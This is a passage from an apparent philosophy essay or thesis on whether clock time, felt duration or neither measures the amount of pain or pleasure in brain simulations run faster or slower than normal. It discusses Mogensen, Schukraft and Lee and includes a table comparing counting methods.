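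The comparison with hormones works if pain is like a quantity that a process uses up, but not if it is more like brightness, since a lamp that shines for twice as long gives twice as much light. The thesis also reports Mogensen's response that people may be their feelings rather than their thoughts, in which case it is unclear why the speed of thought should determine how much of the subject there is. This is less of a problem for a uniform rescaling than it might be for a drug or an emergency, because the processes behind feelings and thoughts speed up by the same factor.

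Another reply comes from a reader's comment on Mogensen's *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, an informal summary of his argument. Lowering a processor's clock rate lengthens the wait between steps but doesn't make signals travel through it more slowly. If nothing is felt during the wait, a slower run contains no more experience than a faster one, even when experience is measured in clock time.

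Anyone who measures pain in clock time therefore has to decide whether to include the time a simulation spends waiting. If waiting is included, pausing a simulation overnight mid-headache adds hours of pain while no process is running. If it is excluded, two simulations that run at the same overall speed could contain different amounts of pain if one uses slow circuits and the other uses fast circuits with long waits. Both results are unattractive, though the second is at least consistent.

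A weaker argument compares duration with intensity. Jason Schukraft, who studied animals' experience of time for Rethink Priorities, argued that the felt strength of an electric shock matters, rather than the strength of the current, and that duration should work the same way. Mogensen answers that when someone touches a hot stove, the contact and the burning sensation each have a duration. The sensation's duration is the one that matters, and a clock can measure it.

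Schukraft gave a 70 percent chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. Mogensen puts the chance at 10 to 30 percent, mainly because he doubts whether such differences matter morally rather than whether they exist.

### Whether experience has an amount at all

Mogensen can reject felt duration without holding that clock time matters. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Mogensen (2023) gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself. The length of a pain might normally be a sign of some deeper property that makes the pain bad and has nothing essential to do with time. All of Simone's runs might share that property, so her lives could be equally good even if felt duration was irrelevant. He doesn't say what the property is, and the published article doesn't mention this possibility.

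Lee goes further, arguing that there is no "phenomenal duration", a property that is part of what a stretch of experience is like and measures how long it feels. In his view, each short experience, or "atom", presents a stretch of time all at once, much as a single state does in the account of Comolatti and colleagues. The experience of a tone as half a second long belongs to one atom. A longer stretch of experience is just a series of atoms that share no common scale.

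Lee illustrates this with two people, Quickly and Slowly. Slowly experiences a one-second sound the way Quickly experiences a two-second sound. If both have five minutes of equally intense pain, they feel the same pain at every moment, so Lee finds no relevant difference between the pains themselves. Slowly may remember the pain as lasting longer, but such impressions can change later or never form, and erasing them wouldn't make the pain less bad.

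By the same reasoning, Lee pairs each moment of a five-minute pain with one in a fifteen-minute pain of the same intensity and finds no intrinsic difference in how they feel. Mogensen treats a pairing like this as a reason to reject a theory, but Lee accepts the result and admits it conflicts with common sense. Many readers will take it as a reason to doubt his premises. If the atoms were separate and countable, for example, the longer pain would contain three times as many. Lee avoids this by allowing them to overlap in a "messy continuum".

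He also considers measuring experience by how much information it contains. The measure could be how improbable a perception is, how large the brain's representation of it is, how fine-grained perception is, or how many events serve as cues to time. These measures can disagree, and none fits felt duration well. Closing your eyes removes a lot of information, for example, but it doesn't make time speed up. Mogensen has a similar worry about comparing amounts of thought in very different minds, which he likens to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. He also notes, citing Lee's later chapter *Making sense of subjective time*, that several different changes in the mind might each feel like time slowing down.

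These doubts are more serious for comparisons between a person and a bird than for comparisons between two runs of one program. At s = 1,000, every measure of information or thought per clock second is a thousand times its value at s = 1, so it doesn't matter which measure a theorist chooses. Lee can still deny that any of these measures is a feature of the experience. But he can't object that the two runs lack a common unit, because each event in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

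### A ten-minute pain at a thousand times normal speed

The ten minutes in "a ten-minute pain at s = 1,000" can be model time or clock time. Ten model minutes take 0.6 clock seconds, while ten clock minutes contain 10,000 model minutes, or almost seven days. The table is based on an assumed functional moment of 200 model milliseconds. Its last two rows cover a hypothetical case in which each moment at s = 1 consists of a 50-millisecond burst of pain and a 150-millisecond gap.

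| Way of counting | Ten minutes at s = 1 | Ten model minutes at s = 1,000 | Ten clock minutes at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Felt duration, if it follows model time | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 6.9 days |
| Number of functional moments | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Clock time in pain, if bursts shrink with the gaps | 2.5 minutes | 0.15 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
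| Clock time in pain, if bursts expand to fill the gaps | 2.5 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 10 minutes |

On Lee's view there would be no row to add, since the pain has no intrinsic amount.

An operator who has to simulate a painful medical procedure could run it at s = 1,000. This would reduce the patient's pain a thousandfold by the clock count but make no difference by the felt count. If the operator left the patient in pain for ten minutes at that speed, the patient would suffer for ten minutes by the clock count and about a week by the felt count.

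The counts also differ for slow simulations. The human-scale model of Lu and colleagues ran at about s = 0.01, so ten model minutes took nearly 17 hours. If a brain simulation that slow were conscious, measuring welfare in clock time would make a ten-minute headache a hundred times as bad as the same headache in a living person, and a ten-minute pleasure a hundred times as good. On that measure, running happy simulations more slowly would increase the total happiness in the world without adding a thought or feeling to any of them.
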